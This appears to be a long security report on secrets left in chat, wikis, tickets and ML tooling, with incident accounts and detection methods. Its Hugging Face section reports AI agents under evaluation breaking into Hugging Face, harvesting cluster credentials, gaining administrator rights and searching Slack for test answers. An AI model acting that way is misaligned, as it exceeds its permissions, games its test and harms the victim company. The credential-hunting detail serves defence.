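With a rate per ticket and a validity rate, it is possible to estimate roughly what an intruder could find in an hour or two. Say the intruder uses Marta's account to read 50 tickets, a few more than the 36 that the intruder at Cloudflare opened in 2023. Take GitGuardian's 6.1% at face value as the chance that any one ticket contains a secret. The chance that a ticket contains none is then 0.939. If the tickets are independent of one another, the chance that all 50 contain none is 0.939 multiplied by itself 50 times, which is about 0.04:

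1 − 0.939^50 ≈ 0.96

So the intruder has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one secret, and would see about three on average. If each ticket with a secret has just one, and 12% of the secrets work, the chance that a given ticket contains a working secret is 0.061 × 0.12, or about 0.0073. The same calculation then gives:

1 − (1 − 0.0073)^50 ≈ 0.31

That is about a 31% chance of at least one working secret, from an afternoon's reading with the most ordinary account in the company.

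The independence assumption is doubtful because secrets cluster. Some teams paste passwords into tickets repeatedly, and others may never do it. In an extreme case, all the secrets might be in a tenth of the projects, with 61% of the tickets there containing one, and the average across the company would still be 6.1%. But an intruder who picked one project at random and read 50 of its tickets would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a secret. Several tickets may also contain the same password, in which case all the copies work or none do. Assuming independence therefore makes both results too high for tickets read at random.

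However, intruders search by subject, as the one at Cloudflare did, rather than reading at random. When a search leads them to the right project, clustering becomes an advantage. The calculation leaves this out, so it could easily understate what a competent intruder finds.

The 12% rate comes from exposed code servers and is probably too low for tickets. It counts every password that an outsider couldn't test as dead, and tickets are likely to contain many such passwords. Using 34%, the estimated rate for secrets that belong to a known service, raises the chance of at least one working secret from 31% to about 65%. But 12% might also be too high, because logs and recordings of browser traffic often contain tokens that expire within hours and are useless by the time an intruder reads an old ticket. Many passwords and cloud keys, however, stay valid for years after they leak.

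The rate per ticket affects the result far more than either of these assumptions. The table repeats the calculation with the 2% that Ahmed and colleagues found in public issue reports, and then with GitGuardian's 6.1%, treated as a share of projects. The last row assumes that the secrets are spread evenly and that each project has 1,000 tickets, which is only a guess.

| Assumed rate | At least one secret in 50 tickets | At least one working secret, if 12% work |
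|---|---|---|
| 6.1% of tickets | 96% | 31% |
| 2% of tickets | 64% | 11% |
| 6.1% of projects, with 1,000 tickets each | 0.3% | 0.04% |

If the first row is right, reading tickets would be one of the easiest ways to get further into a company. If the third is right, an intruder reading at random would almost always find nothing, and would have to rely on the search box. The published evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth, although confirmed cases of intruders searching tickets suggest that those intruders think it worth the effort.

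A company can estimate its own rate with fairly little work by having its security team read 500 randomly chosen tickets. The team should find about 30 with secrets if the company's rate matches the highest in the table, and about ten if it matches the middle one. At the lowest rate, it would almost certainly find none. Unlike outside researchers, the team can also ask each system's owner whether the password still works, including passwords for databases that can't be reached from the internet.

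## Cloud keys and cluster tokens in machine-learning teams

Machine-learning teams use the same chat, wikis and tickets as their colleagues, but they also hold keys to rented computing power, large stores of training data and sometimes a model that cost millions to train. No public study appears to have measured how many plaintext keys are in these teams' chat and wikis. The available counts come mostly from public code, and a few incidents at AI developers show what particular keys gave access to.

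### What a researcher's keys open

Suppose Marta's company hires a machine-learning researcher, Joana, to build a model that predicts which customers will cancel. Her login triggers a prompt on her phone, as Marta's does. By the end of her first week she also has half a dozen keys that never trigger a prompt, because her programs use them while she is doing something else.

One credential that machine-learning teams use is a cloud key for the storage that holds their training data. The key gives access to whichever folders an administrator has allowed. Because researchers keep asking for access to more folders, an administrator in a hurry may allow all of them. AWS's long-term keys never expire, and the key files that Google Cloud issues for service accounts don't expire by default.

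Joana writes most of her early code in a notebook, a document that keeps code, charts and comments together and lets her run a few lines at a time (Jupyter is the best-known kind). She wants to load one file, so she pastes the cloud key into the top of the notebook. The notebook also saves whatever the code prints. If Joana prints the connection settings to find out why a download fails, the key appears in the output and stays in the saved file even after she deletes it from the code. She later posts the notebook in the team's chat because her colleagues want the charts.

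To train the model, Joana needs a cluster, a group of computers that many people share. Companies often run theirs with Kubernetes, software that starts programs on whichever machines have room. She identifies herself to it with a cluster token or certificate stored in a settings file on her laptop. Either one may give access to more than her own jobs, because anyone who can start a program in one section of the cluster can usually make it read the secrets stored there, including those of other people's programs.

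Recent versions of Kubernetes give programs tokens that last about an hour by default and renew them automatically. Older versions created tokens with no expiry date, and some of those are still in use. Kubernetes' standard setup tool creates an administrator certificate that lasts a year, and Kubernetes cannot revoke individual certificates. Settings files containing these credentials get into chat because connecting to a cluster for the first time is fiddly, and a colleague may send a working file to a newcomer who is stuck.

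Many research groups instead use Slurm, a scheduler that queues jobs. Users who have logged in to the cluster's login machine can normally submit jobs without another secret, so the main credential to protect is the one for logging in, usually an SSH key. An SSH key is a pair of files, one private and one public. It has no expiry date and works on every machine that lists its public half. A passphrase can protect the private file, but people often leave it off if a program has to use the key overnight.

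A job may wait in the queue for ten hours and start at three in the morning, when Joana can't type in a password. So she writes her keys into the job script, for the same reason that Tomás wrote passwords into his maintenance scripts. Job scripts are also shared more than most scripts. Getting one to run properly on a particular cluster takes a while, so new colleagues start by copying somebody else's, keys included. Researchers also like a program to record its full settings when it starts, so that they can repeat the experiment later. If the settings include a key, it ends up in the log.

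A cluster's file server holds a home directory for each user that every machine in the cluster can open, so a job finds the same files wherever it runs. Many tools save their login keys in that directory as plain text. On some Linux systems, particularly older ones, other users can read a new home directory unless its owner changes the permissions. SSH won't use a private key that other users can read, but many other tools don't check. An intruder who takes over any account on such a cluster may therefore be able to read several people's keys.

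Joana has two more keys for outside services. One is a model-hub token, which lets her programs download models from a site such as Hugging Face and upload new ones. Users can limit a token to reading or to particular models, but people make and keep tokens with full read and write access because those never cause permission errors. The other is a key for an experiment tracker, such as Weights & Biases, which records the settings and results of every training run. Teams sometimes share one key in chat so that everyone's runs appear on one page. The tracker may also record the command that started each run and whatever the program printed, which can include other secrets. If Joana puts her storage key in that command, everybody who can see the run can see the key.

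### When a key reaches the weights

A training run can take weeks, so the program regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, in case of a crash. Teams usually store checkpoints in cloud storage or on the cluster's file server. Anyone with a key that grants read access to that storage can read the weights, even if the key was created for another purpose.

| Key | How long it usually lasts | When it reaches model weights | What it reaches otherwise |
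|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage key | Until somebody deletes it; temporary keys last hours | When it can read the folder with the checkpoints | Training data, results, backups |
| Kubernetes token or certificate | About an hour for a program's token, often a year for a certificate; some old tokens never expire | When it can start programs or read secrets where the model trains or runs | Logs, or one small project |
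| SSH key | Until somebody removes it from each machine | When its owner can read checkpoints on the cluster's file server | Code, job scripts, the owner's own files |
| Model-hub token | Until its owner deletes it | When the team keeps private models on the hub | Models that anyone can download |
| Experiment-tracking key | Usually until its owner deletes it | When the team uploads checkpoints to the tracker | Settings, charts, logs |
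| Key for a commercial AI model | Usually until its owner deletes it | Almost never, because customers can use the model but not download it | Paid use of the model, sometimes uploaded files |

A key can also lead to the weights indirectly. Suppose Joana's tracking key opens only charts and logs, but one log contains a key to the storage that holds the weights. An intruder who finds the tracking key in chat can read that log and use the storage key to reach the weights.

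Copying the weights can then take minutes or hours, depending on the model's size. Each of a model's learned numbers commonly takes up two bytes, so a model with 400 billion of them is 800 gigabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about an hour and three-quarters, while a model with 7 billion takes about two minutes. Checkpoints can be several times larger because they often include extra numbers needed to resume training.

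An AI developer can avoid much of this by keeping the weights on a few secured servers and letting researchers use the model without being able to copy it, but it can't do the same with its research. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's earlier work on stolen weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. They point out that researchers' code sits on hard drives and in documentation and collaboration tools, and that people share findings through many channels.

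Research on making algorithms more efficient is worth stealing. "Algorithmic progress in language models" reports that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain each year. An intruder in a research team's chat may find that kind of knowledge discussed openly, and then has less reason to look for further credentials.

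RAND's new framework lets a developer choose different levels of protection for weights and insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth of five levels and its insights at the second, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That could be a sensible way to spend a security budget, but only if nothing stored in the less protected places gives access to the better protected ones. A storage key in a researcher's notebook might give an intruder that access.

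### What the counts of leaked AI keys measure

The largest count comes from public code on GitHub, where GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Leaked secrets of all kinds rose by 34%, to 28.65 million.

Some of the difference probably comes from better detection. GitGuardian added 105 detectors for particular services during the year, many of them for AI services, so it could recognise keys it would previously have put in a general category. The total is also hard to reconcile with another figure in the same report. Service-specific detectors found 55.4% of all the secrets, about 15.9 million, and 3.4% of those, about 540,000, were for AI services. GitGuardian doesn't explain the remaining 735,000 or so, which its software may have classified as AI-related from the surrounding text.

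Even a perfect count would cover everyone who uses AI services, not only machine-learning teams. A student who publishes the code for a weekend chatbot project with a key in it adds one to the total. GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. A thief could use those keys to run up somebody's bill, but not to get into DeepSeek's weights or anyone's cluster. The count is good evidence that people who use AI services leak keys in large numbers, but poor evidence of what a research team writes in its chat.

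The figure for experiment trackers is more relevant, because the people who need these keys mostly train or test models. Leaks of Weights & Biases keys rose by 114%. GitGuardian does not give the number of leaked keys, so the starting number could be a few hundred or tens of thousands. It also describes leaks of Hugging Face tokens as stable, and those tokens are probably more likely than Weights & Biases keys to give access to a private model.

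GitGuardian also counted 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI assistants to other tools. Only 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid. An intruder might find similar files in an engineer's home directory. The assistant needs a key for each tool, and the simplest setup puts all the keys in one file. The count covers only published files, though, and most such files stay on private machines.

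One of GitGuardian's datasets comes from private machines. A malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through packages that programmers install and collected secrets from the machines it reached. GitGuardian analysed the data taken from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held over a hundred. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so removing it from one file would usually have left several other copies.

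This is probably the best substitute for a survey of researchers' home directories, but it has serious gaps. Of the machines, 59% were servers that build and test software automatically. The victims were programmers who used the infected packages, which are used more in web development than in machine learning. GitGuardian thinks its numbers are too low, because the program did not look in the folders where AI assistants keep their notes.

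In November 2025, the cloud security vendor Wiz reported that 65% of the companies it had examined from the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, had leaked verified secrets on GitHub. Besides the companies' current code, its researchers searched deleted copies of projects and employees' personal repositories. At one company, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy gave access to about a thousand private models, and tracking keys exposed training data.

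The 65% figure has the same weakness as Legit Security's finding that every organisation exposed something, because a company with one leaked key counts the same as a company with fifty. It also includes secrets in employees' own projects, over which the company may have little control. The thousand models are more informative because they confirm that a hub token, which sounds minor, can open a company's most valuable files. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings never reached the company or got no answer, which gives no reason to think these companies were unusually well prepared.

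In late 2023, Lasso Security, another vendor, found 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens in public places on Hugging Face and GitHub. The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. 655 of them allowed writing as well as reading, and some gave full access to the pages of well-known model makers, including Meta's page for Llama 2. An intruder could have replaced a model that thousands of people download. Hugging Face has since encouraged users to create tokens with narrower rights, so a search today might find less dangerous ones.

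The evidence that notebooks leak credentials is thinner than their bad reputation suggests. Wiz's researchers named them in 2025 as a rich source of leaked AI keys, which is plausible because notebooks save their output, but the researchers gave no rate per notebook. Many public notebooks are course exercises and demonstrations, which differ considerably from what a company's researchers share with each other.

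Together these counts make it plausible that an intruder who reads a machine-learning team's messages and files will find keys of these kinds, but none of them is enough to estimate how often. GitGuardian's general rates for Slack and Jira, though flawed, are still the closest thing to an estimate for such a team's chat, and nobody knows whether the rates for machine-learning teams are higher or lower.

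### Microsoft's 38 terabytes

In June 2023 Wiz found that a link published by Microsoft's AI researchers gave access to far more than they had intended. The researchers had put code for image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link for downloading the models from Microsoft's cloud storage. Such a link includes a signed token that specifies what the holder can open, what they can do there, and when access expires. This token covered the entire 38-terabyte storage account and let people change and delete files as well as read them.

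The token was meant for downloading models, but it also gave access to backups of two employees' workstations in the same account. The backups contained passwords for Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

The link had been public since July 2020. When the token expired in October 2021, the team renewed it until 2051. People choose such distant dates because the download link in the published code breaks when the token expires. Administrators had little chance of noticing, since Azure keeps no list of tokens of this type. Anyone who holds the account's main key can create one, and cancelling it requires replacing that key.

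Microsoft cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported it. The company said the link had exposed no customer data and had put no other internal services at risk. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the link, but it was exposed for nearly three years, and a company can't check who read its files unless it kept storage logs from the beginning. An intruder could have used this link without first getting into Microsoft's network. The same token in an internal notebook would have given the same access to the 38 terabytes, but only to people who could read the notebook.

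### OpenAI's internal forum

Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and read a forum where employees discussed the company's newest work. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing people who knew about the incident. The intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from the discussions but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the intruder had taken no customer information and they believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

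The public evidence doesn't establish that this was a near miss for OpenAI's weights, though people sometimes cite it as one. There is no public information on how the intruder got in, whether anyone had posted a key in the forum, or whether the intruder looked for one. The intruder may have stopped there because OpenAI kept the models well apart from its chat, or because the discussions were what the intruder wanted. The case fits Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' concern better than a concern about passwords, since the loss was the content of the messages.

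### Hugging Face in July 2026

The fullest public record of an intruder collecting credentials at an AI company comes from Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models and runs its own clusters. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, and they were looking for the answers to the test. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

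Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the machines that process uploads, then harvested cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company published a detailed timeline on 27 July. According to its summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents also got a processing program to reveal its environment, the set of values a program receives when it starts. Developers often put secrets there to keep them out of the code, and this environment contained secrets and tokens.

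The credentials included AWS keys and a fixed password for an internal database, according to *Every credential was a read* (2026), a retelling of the timeline by Delinea, which sells systems for managing credentials. The password opened the only database the agents got into. Hugging Face checked its logs and found that the agents had changed nothing in the database and had not copied data in bulk.

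The agents took the next credentials from the cluster. Kubernetes gives every program a token by default, and the agents read the token of the program they controlled. They also obtained the temporary cloud credentials of the machine it ran on, which had wider rights. Hugging Face has since blocked programs on its clusters from fetching machine credentials.

These rights let the agents read the cluster's own store of secrets, where a single entry held 136 keys. Hugging Face traces everything that followed to that entry. One of the keys was for the company's VPN, and the agents used it to register their own devices 181 times. Another belonged to a broker, an internal service that connects to the clusters. Hugging Face had given the broker the same credential, with full administrator rights, on many clusters. This let the agents become administrators of two clusters within one second and later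 reach most of the others.

The agents also got a signing key that Hugging Face's systems use to issue identity tokens. Losing the key is worse than losing a token, because whoever holds it can make new tokens that look genuine, and cancelling the old ones doesn't help. Hugging Face replaced the key. It saw the agents use forged tokens only to read their own private datasets.

All of these secrets were stored where programs needed them, and none came from a chat message, a wiki page or a notebook. A company with no secrets in its chat could have lost the same keys. The nearest parallel is the Uber breach, in which the intruder reportedly got an administrator's password for the central credential store from a single script.

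The agents needed software flaws to get started, but after that they gained most of their new access with credentials they had read. This supports Delinea's broader point that the intrusion was mostly a matter of reading. Delinea also says that ten of the twelve steps were reads and that none of them defeated a login control, but its own labels mark only four steps as reads and another four as using what the agents had found. Two more steps created new tokens, and the remaining two were the malicious upload and the code it ran.

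In September, *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by the outside investigators Swarm traces, reported that agents got into Hugging Face's internal Slack and searched it for information about their test. The report draws on more than 80,000 pieces of code that the agents had left in public web links. If it is right, this is the closest known case to AI agents searching a victim's chat, though they were reportedly looking for test answers, not passwords. The recovered code shows what the agents tried to run, which did not always work, and Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed.

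Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched material from its own investigation, but its July disclosure doesn't mention Slack. There is therefore good evidence that the agents tried to find secrets in Slack messages. It is less certain that they succeeded, and nobody has reported that they did.

Hugging Face revoked and rotated the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It also advised its users to rotate their tokens. Revoking the credentials mattered because the agents' public links contained some of the company's keys and stayed online for more than two months. When the investigators reported the links in September, Hugging Face confirmed that it had revoked all the access keys in July.

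The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test, and Hugging Face found no tampering with public models. This was partly because of what the agents were looking for. They had administrator rights on several clusters at a company that stores many private models, and a thief looking for model weights would have had different priorities. The published accounts don't establish whether any of the stolen credentials could have given access to those models.

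### Whether machine-learning teams are worse than average

Machine-learning work should produce more stray keys than most. Researchers run many quick experiments, most of which fail, and nobody cleans up the failed ones, so their keys stay valid in forgotten folders. Researchers also share clusters and copy one another's job scripts. They adopt new services early, and GitGuardian notes that GitHub's automatic blocking takes a while to cover a new provider's keys. A company's own scanner also can't search for a new key format until someone adds it.

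Small teams have the fewest defences against credential leaks. In early 2026 GitGuardian found more than 180 leaked secrets in public workspaces belonging to users of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. One was a set of Kubernetes credentials with full access to a financial start-up's cluster. A large company would probably have divided that access among several people with narrower rights.

In 2025, 3.2% of code changes made with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets, compared with an average of 1.5% on public GitHub. Claude Code's rate peaked in August and had fallen to the level of human programmers by December. Its changes were also larger for much of the year, so the early gap may partly reflect the amount of code.

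A well-run platform can remove much of the risk. If the cluster gives each job a temporary credential when it starts, researchers never see a key and have nothing to paste into a notebook. A large AI developer can afford to build such a system and can also store model weights where few employees' accounts can reach them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already take the measures at their lower security levels, though this is a tentative expert judgement rather than the result of an inspection.

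Central platforms also concentrate secrets. Hugging Face had 136 keys in one place. Even a well-funded company's platform may not cover everything. Microsoft had one of the world's largest security teams when its researchers published their link, and Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI's main code repository through an employee's assistant account.

The risk from stray keys probably depends on the size of the organisation. A start-up or university group with one cluster and one storage key for everybody is probably worse at protecting its keys than an ordinary company, since it has more keys per person and nobody whose job is to look after them. The largest developers may well have fewer stray keys per researcher than most companies, but each key could give access to much more. Joana's company is closer to the start-up. Its training data, checkpoints and backups are all in one storage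 account, and the key to that account is at the top of the notebook she posted in chat.

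## Finding exposed secrets and noticing an intruder's search

A company can search its own chat and wiki for exposed secrets, and it can watch for an intruder who is searching for them. Few messages contain a secret and few employees' accounts are being used by an intruder, so in either case even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

### How a scanner decides that a string is a secret

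Secret scanners typically look for strings with a known form, measure how random each string looks, examine the text around it and, where possible, test whether the string works. Products combine these stages differently, and some leave one out.

Patterns work best on keys with a fixed format. Some services also add a checksum to their keys, a few extra characters calculated from the others, so a scanner can discard any string whose checksum doesn't match. Scanners need looser patterns for passwords, and these match a lot of harmless text. When Ahmed and colleagues applied 761 patterns written for program code to issue reports, they had to add another 22 to remove common harmless strings, such as the identifiers for saved versions of a program.

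Randomness helps because computers generate most keys, while people choose words and dates. Scanners usually measure it with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is one character's share of the string, and the sum runs over each distinct character. In "password", the letter s makes up 2/8 of the string and each of the other six letters makes up 1/8. The s contributes 2/8 × 2 = 0.5 and the others contribute 6 × 1/8 × 3 = 2.25, so the total is 2.75 bits per character. In a string of 20 different characters, each makes up 1/20, and the total is log₂ 20, or about 4.32.

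A scanner might therefore flag everything above 3.5, which would catch many keys but also many harmless identifiers. A saved version of a program often has an identifier of 40 random digits and letters from a to f, which typically scores about 3.7. The first 20 letters of the alphabet, in order, score 4.32, the same as a random key of that length, because the formula depends only on how often each character appears, not on the order.

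The same threshold misses the passwords people choose. "Summer2026!" scores about 3.10, and no string of 11 characters or fewer can reach 3.5, however random it is, because log₂ 11 is 3.46. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) uses an entropy below 3.5 as part of its definition of a password. A scanner that relied on entropy would be least useful for chat, where people probably share more passwords than in code.

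### Why most alerts can be wrong

A scanner's recall is the share of real secrets it finds, and its precision is the share of its alerts that are right. A scanner can have high recall but very low precision if secrets are rare.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 chat messages, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) contain a secret. Its scanner catches 90% of the messages with secrets and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That produces 900 true alerts and, from the 999,000 harmless messages, 9,990 false alerts. Only about 8% of the 10,890 alerts are correct, and reviewing them all at one minute each would take about 180 hours.

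Better recall would hardly improve precision. If the scanner caught 99% of the secrets, only 9% of its alerts would be correct. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of harmless messages would raise precision to about 47%. The share of messages that contain secrets matters just as much. If it were 2%, about 65% of the original scanner's alerts would be correct. A vendor's precision figure is therefore hard to use unless the vendor also gives the share of secrets in the text it tested.

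### What language models add

People can often tell a real key from an example by reading the sentence around it. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether language models could do the same, using their 54,148 labelled strings from public issue reports. They gave each model a string that the patterns had picked out, along with 200 characters of the surrounding text, and the model classified the string as a secret or not.

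The researchers gave some general-purpose models either instructions alone or instructions with a few examples. They trained smaller models further on three-quarters of the labelled strings, then tested them on 8,123 unseen strings, 888 of which were secrets. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) later added results for TruffleHog and Gitleaks, two widely used scanners.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
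|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 6.8% | 100% |
| Patterns and entropy | 11.2% | 97.5% |
| Gitleaks | 49.1% | 90.2% |
| TruffleHog | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o, with a few examples | 70.5% | 92.9% |
| CodeBERT, a small model, after training | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Qwen-7B, a larger model, after training | 94.8% | 94.1% |

Adding context to the patterns helped far more than adding entropy, which made little difference. The trained models also beat GPT-4o, although GPT-4o is old and newer models would probably do better. A company can run a model as small as CodeBERT on its own machine, without sending its messages to anyone else.

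The patterns' perfect recall is an artefact of the benchmark, which contains only strings that the patterns had found. The researchers read 500 randomly chosen reports and found no secrets that the patterns had missed. But at the rates in their data, 500 reports would contain only about 10 to 60 secrets, too few to rule out a miss rate of several per cent.

People disagree about what counts as a secret, which also limits how well any scanner could score. When another researcher relabelled 1,000 of the strings, the new labels matched the originals on 99.4% of them, but all six disagreements were among the 74 strings that at least one person had called a secret. One hard case was the password "airflow" for the program Airflow. The human labeller marked it as a secret and the model classified it as a harmless default. Either could be right, depending on whether anyone actually used the password.

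The results were much worse on more ordinary text. On 1,489 reports from 178 projects, the model, which Rahman and colleagues say was CodeBERT, found 26 of the 30 secrets but also raised 25 false alarms, so its precision fell to 51%. Much of the drop came from secrets being less common in these reports. Even with the same error rates as on the benchmark, the model's precision would have fallen to about 67%. It also wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless text, up from about 0.9% on the benchmark, though with only 51 alerts some of that difference may be chance.

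The imaginary scanner at Marta's company, with its 1% false-alarm rate, was therefore slightly better than this real one. At the real scanner's error rates, only about 5% of the alerts on her company's million messages would be correct. Chat might be easier to scan, since most messages are short and contain nothing that resembles a key.

These results do not show how well a model finds a password described in words, because the models judged only strings that a pattern had already picked out. To find such descriptions, a company has to give the model all of its text, which brings back the problem of rare secrets on a larger scale.

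### Warning people before they post

IssueGuard, the browser extension that Rahman and colleagues built around CodeBERT, checks an issue report as someone writes it. It highlights a suspected secret within about 0.2 seconds, before the person submits the report. Removing the secret then avoids a later clean-up, and the writer usually knows at once whether the string is real, while a security team reading it two years later may not.

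In a trial of the IssueGuard extension, 50 people, half of them developers, each submitted ten reports, five with the extension and five without. Although the researchers had told them to look for secrets, 66% submitted at least one that they had missed when checking by hand. IssueGuard flagged these secrets in the assisted part of the trial. People who aren't expecting a test would probably miss more. Some participants had links to the researchers, so the very high satisfaction scores deserve less weight than the missed secrets.

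A false alarm is more disruptive here than in an overnight scan because it interrupts somebody. Rahman and colleagues argue that people would soon learn to ignore TruffleHog and Gitleaks, which are wrong about half the time on the benchmark. But about half of IssueGuard's warnings on the 178 ordinary projects were also wrong. People may still tolerate it, since it would interrupt fewer than 2% of those writing harmless reports.

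### Whether to fix only the secrets that work

In the last stage, the scanner sends a harmless request to the service that issued a key. If the service accepts the key, it is almost certainly real. Security teams with thousands of alerts are therefore tempted to fix only the secrets that pass this test.

GitGuardian argues in its 2026 report that these teams would miss 46% of critical secrets. According to its press release, the vendors behind those secrets offer no way to check them. The 46% also includes generic secrets, such as the payroll password, which a scanner usually can't check because it has nowhere to try them.

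The argument is sound, but the 46% is less certain. GitGuardian uses its own risk score, which is part of what it sells, to decide which secrets are critical. It also counted only incidents that were still open. If customers fix the working keys first, as GitGuardian complains they do, those keys drop out of the data, and secrets that nobody can test make up a larger share of what remains.

Of 1.3 million secrets that it could not test, GitGuardian rated about 17,000 as critical and another 80,000 as high risk, together roughly one in thirteen. That low share shows why teams are tempted to ignore the whole group, but they would then miss some of their worst problems. If they worked through it in order, they would spend most of their time on minor ones. GitGuardian's answer is to rank secrets by what they open and where they are.

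Testing a secret also leaves a login attempt in the service's records, and several failures may lock an account. Slack's *Anomalous events* includes an alert for somebody testing a credential in suspicious circumstances. A company that tests its own secrets should warn whoever watches for intruders, so that they don't mistake the tests for an attack.

### Which tools record reading and searching

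No scanner finds everything, so a company also needs a way to notice an intruder reading its messages. That depends on an audit log, the record a service keeps of what each account did. Most logs record changes more fully than reading, and the useful parts are often available only on more expensive plans.

In 2023, a US federal agency used a log of who had opened which emails to detect intruders in its email, according to CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023). The agency knew which programs normally opened its mail, so it could recognise activity that didn't fit. CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion.

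ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* identifies the agency as the State Department, which had written its own alert, "Big Yellow Taxi", for this log. Microsoft then found 21 more affected organisations. The log came only with the Premium version of Microsoft's auditing service, so an organisation on the cheaper plan could not have discovered the intrusion this way.

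In 2024 Microsoft began to extend this log to customers on the Standard plan, along with records of searches and of some activity in Teams. CISA (2025) published a guide to using them. Microsoft's setup instructions tell administrators to switch on the logging of searches in email and SharePoint separately for each user. Marta's company would have to do this for 900 accounts and then for every new employee. CISA holds that customers should get good audit logs without paying extra or changing any settings. Standard customers no longer have to pay extra for search records, but they still have to change settings to get them.

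Slack provides audit logs only to customers on its Enterprise plans. Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* lists several hundred kinds of event, but none for a member reading messages in a channel. It does list opening a file and previewing a public channel without joining it. An intruder who used Marta's account to browse dozens of channels she had never joined would leave a series of preview events in the log.

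Slack also records when an AI app reads a channel or searches messages on a user's behalf. An intruder who uses a connected assistant to read a channel may therefore leave a fuller record than one who scrolls through it. People's own searches are in a separate export, available only to staff with a special role.

| Service and plan | Reading that it records | Searches | How long records last |
|---|---|---|---|
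| Slack, Enterprise plans | Files opened, open channels previewed by non-members, reading by AI apps | Yes, by member and search term | 90 days for searches |
| Slack, other plans | No audit log | No export | None |
| Microsoft 365, Audit Standard | Emails opened, some Teams activity | Email and SharePoint, once an administrator switches it on for each user | 180 days |
| Microsoft 365, Audit Premium | As Standard | As Standard | One year for email, SharePoint and OneDrive |

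These periods are short compared with some intrusions. If a company learns in December that somebody took over an account in July, Slack's record of what the intruder searched for is already gone, unless the company exported it.

### Telling an intruder's search from an employee's

Search records alone are not enough to spot an intruder, because employees search for passwords too. Suppose each of the 900 people at Marta's company makes ten searches a day and 1% of these mention a password, usually because somebody has forgotten one. An alert on that word would go off 90 times a day, and nobody would have time to check those alerts for a handful of searches by an intruder.

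Some published advice doesn't cover searches. The October 2024 version of MITRE's ATT&CK entry on credentials in chat included a sample rule with a title about abnormal searches for passwords, but the rule matches sent messages and uploaded files that contain words such as "password". It would raise an alert when Marta's colleague posts the payroll password in a channel, but not when an intruder searches for it. The rule is useful for finding careless sharing, but a company that trusted the title would wrongly think it was detecting intruders' searches.

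In October 2025 MITRE replaced this kind of advice across its catalogue. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detect Unsecured Credentials Shared in Chat Messages* (2025) still concentrates on messages that contain credentials, and its title now reflects that. It adds alerts for ordinary users who use a program to fetch chat histories in bulk, and for unfamiliar apps that ask for permission to read messages. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detecting Unauthorized Collection from Messaging Applications in SaaS and Office Environments* (2025) covers bulk reading in more detail. Each company sets its own message limit, time period and list of exempt staff. Neither document includes a rule for detecting a person who types searches into the search box.

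Bulk reading is easier to detect than searching, because few employees download a thousand messages in a minute. The 2025 theft of Cloudflare's support cases was a bulk download, but it took just over three minutes, so an alert would have helped Cloudflare respond sooner without preventing the theft. The intruder who read Cloudflare's wiki and tickets in 2023 was much harder to distinguish from an employee. The subjects of the 202 pages and 36 tickets the intruder opened were more unusual than their number, which comes to about 24 a day over ten days. An engineer might open that many in a morning.

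Slack's own alerts cover heavy downloading, signs of automated copying, and suspicious searching, though Slack doesn't publish the thresholds. By default, Slack also logs users out when it detects automated copying, and a company can choose to add heavy downloading. Slack doesn't offer automatic logout for suspicious searching, which is reasonable, since it would lock out many employees whose searches were legitimate.

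Slack's engineers advise looking for combinations of alerts rather than treating a single alert as an incident. For example, an account might download many files through an unfamiliar program just after its network address changes. An employee may well do one of these things on a given day, but rarely all of them. The same approach would make search records more useful. Ninety searches for passwords a day are too many to check, but perhaps only one or two come from an account that has just logged in from a new computer.

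### Canary tokens

A canary token is a decoy credential that gives no access and raises an alarm when somebody uses it. Tomás could create a cloud key with no permissions, put it on an old wiki page about backups, and set an alert for any attempt to use it. Employees have almost no reason to try that key, so most alarms would be worth investigating. Alerts on searches for the word "password" would mostly be false alarms, because nearly all of those searches are innocent.

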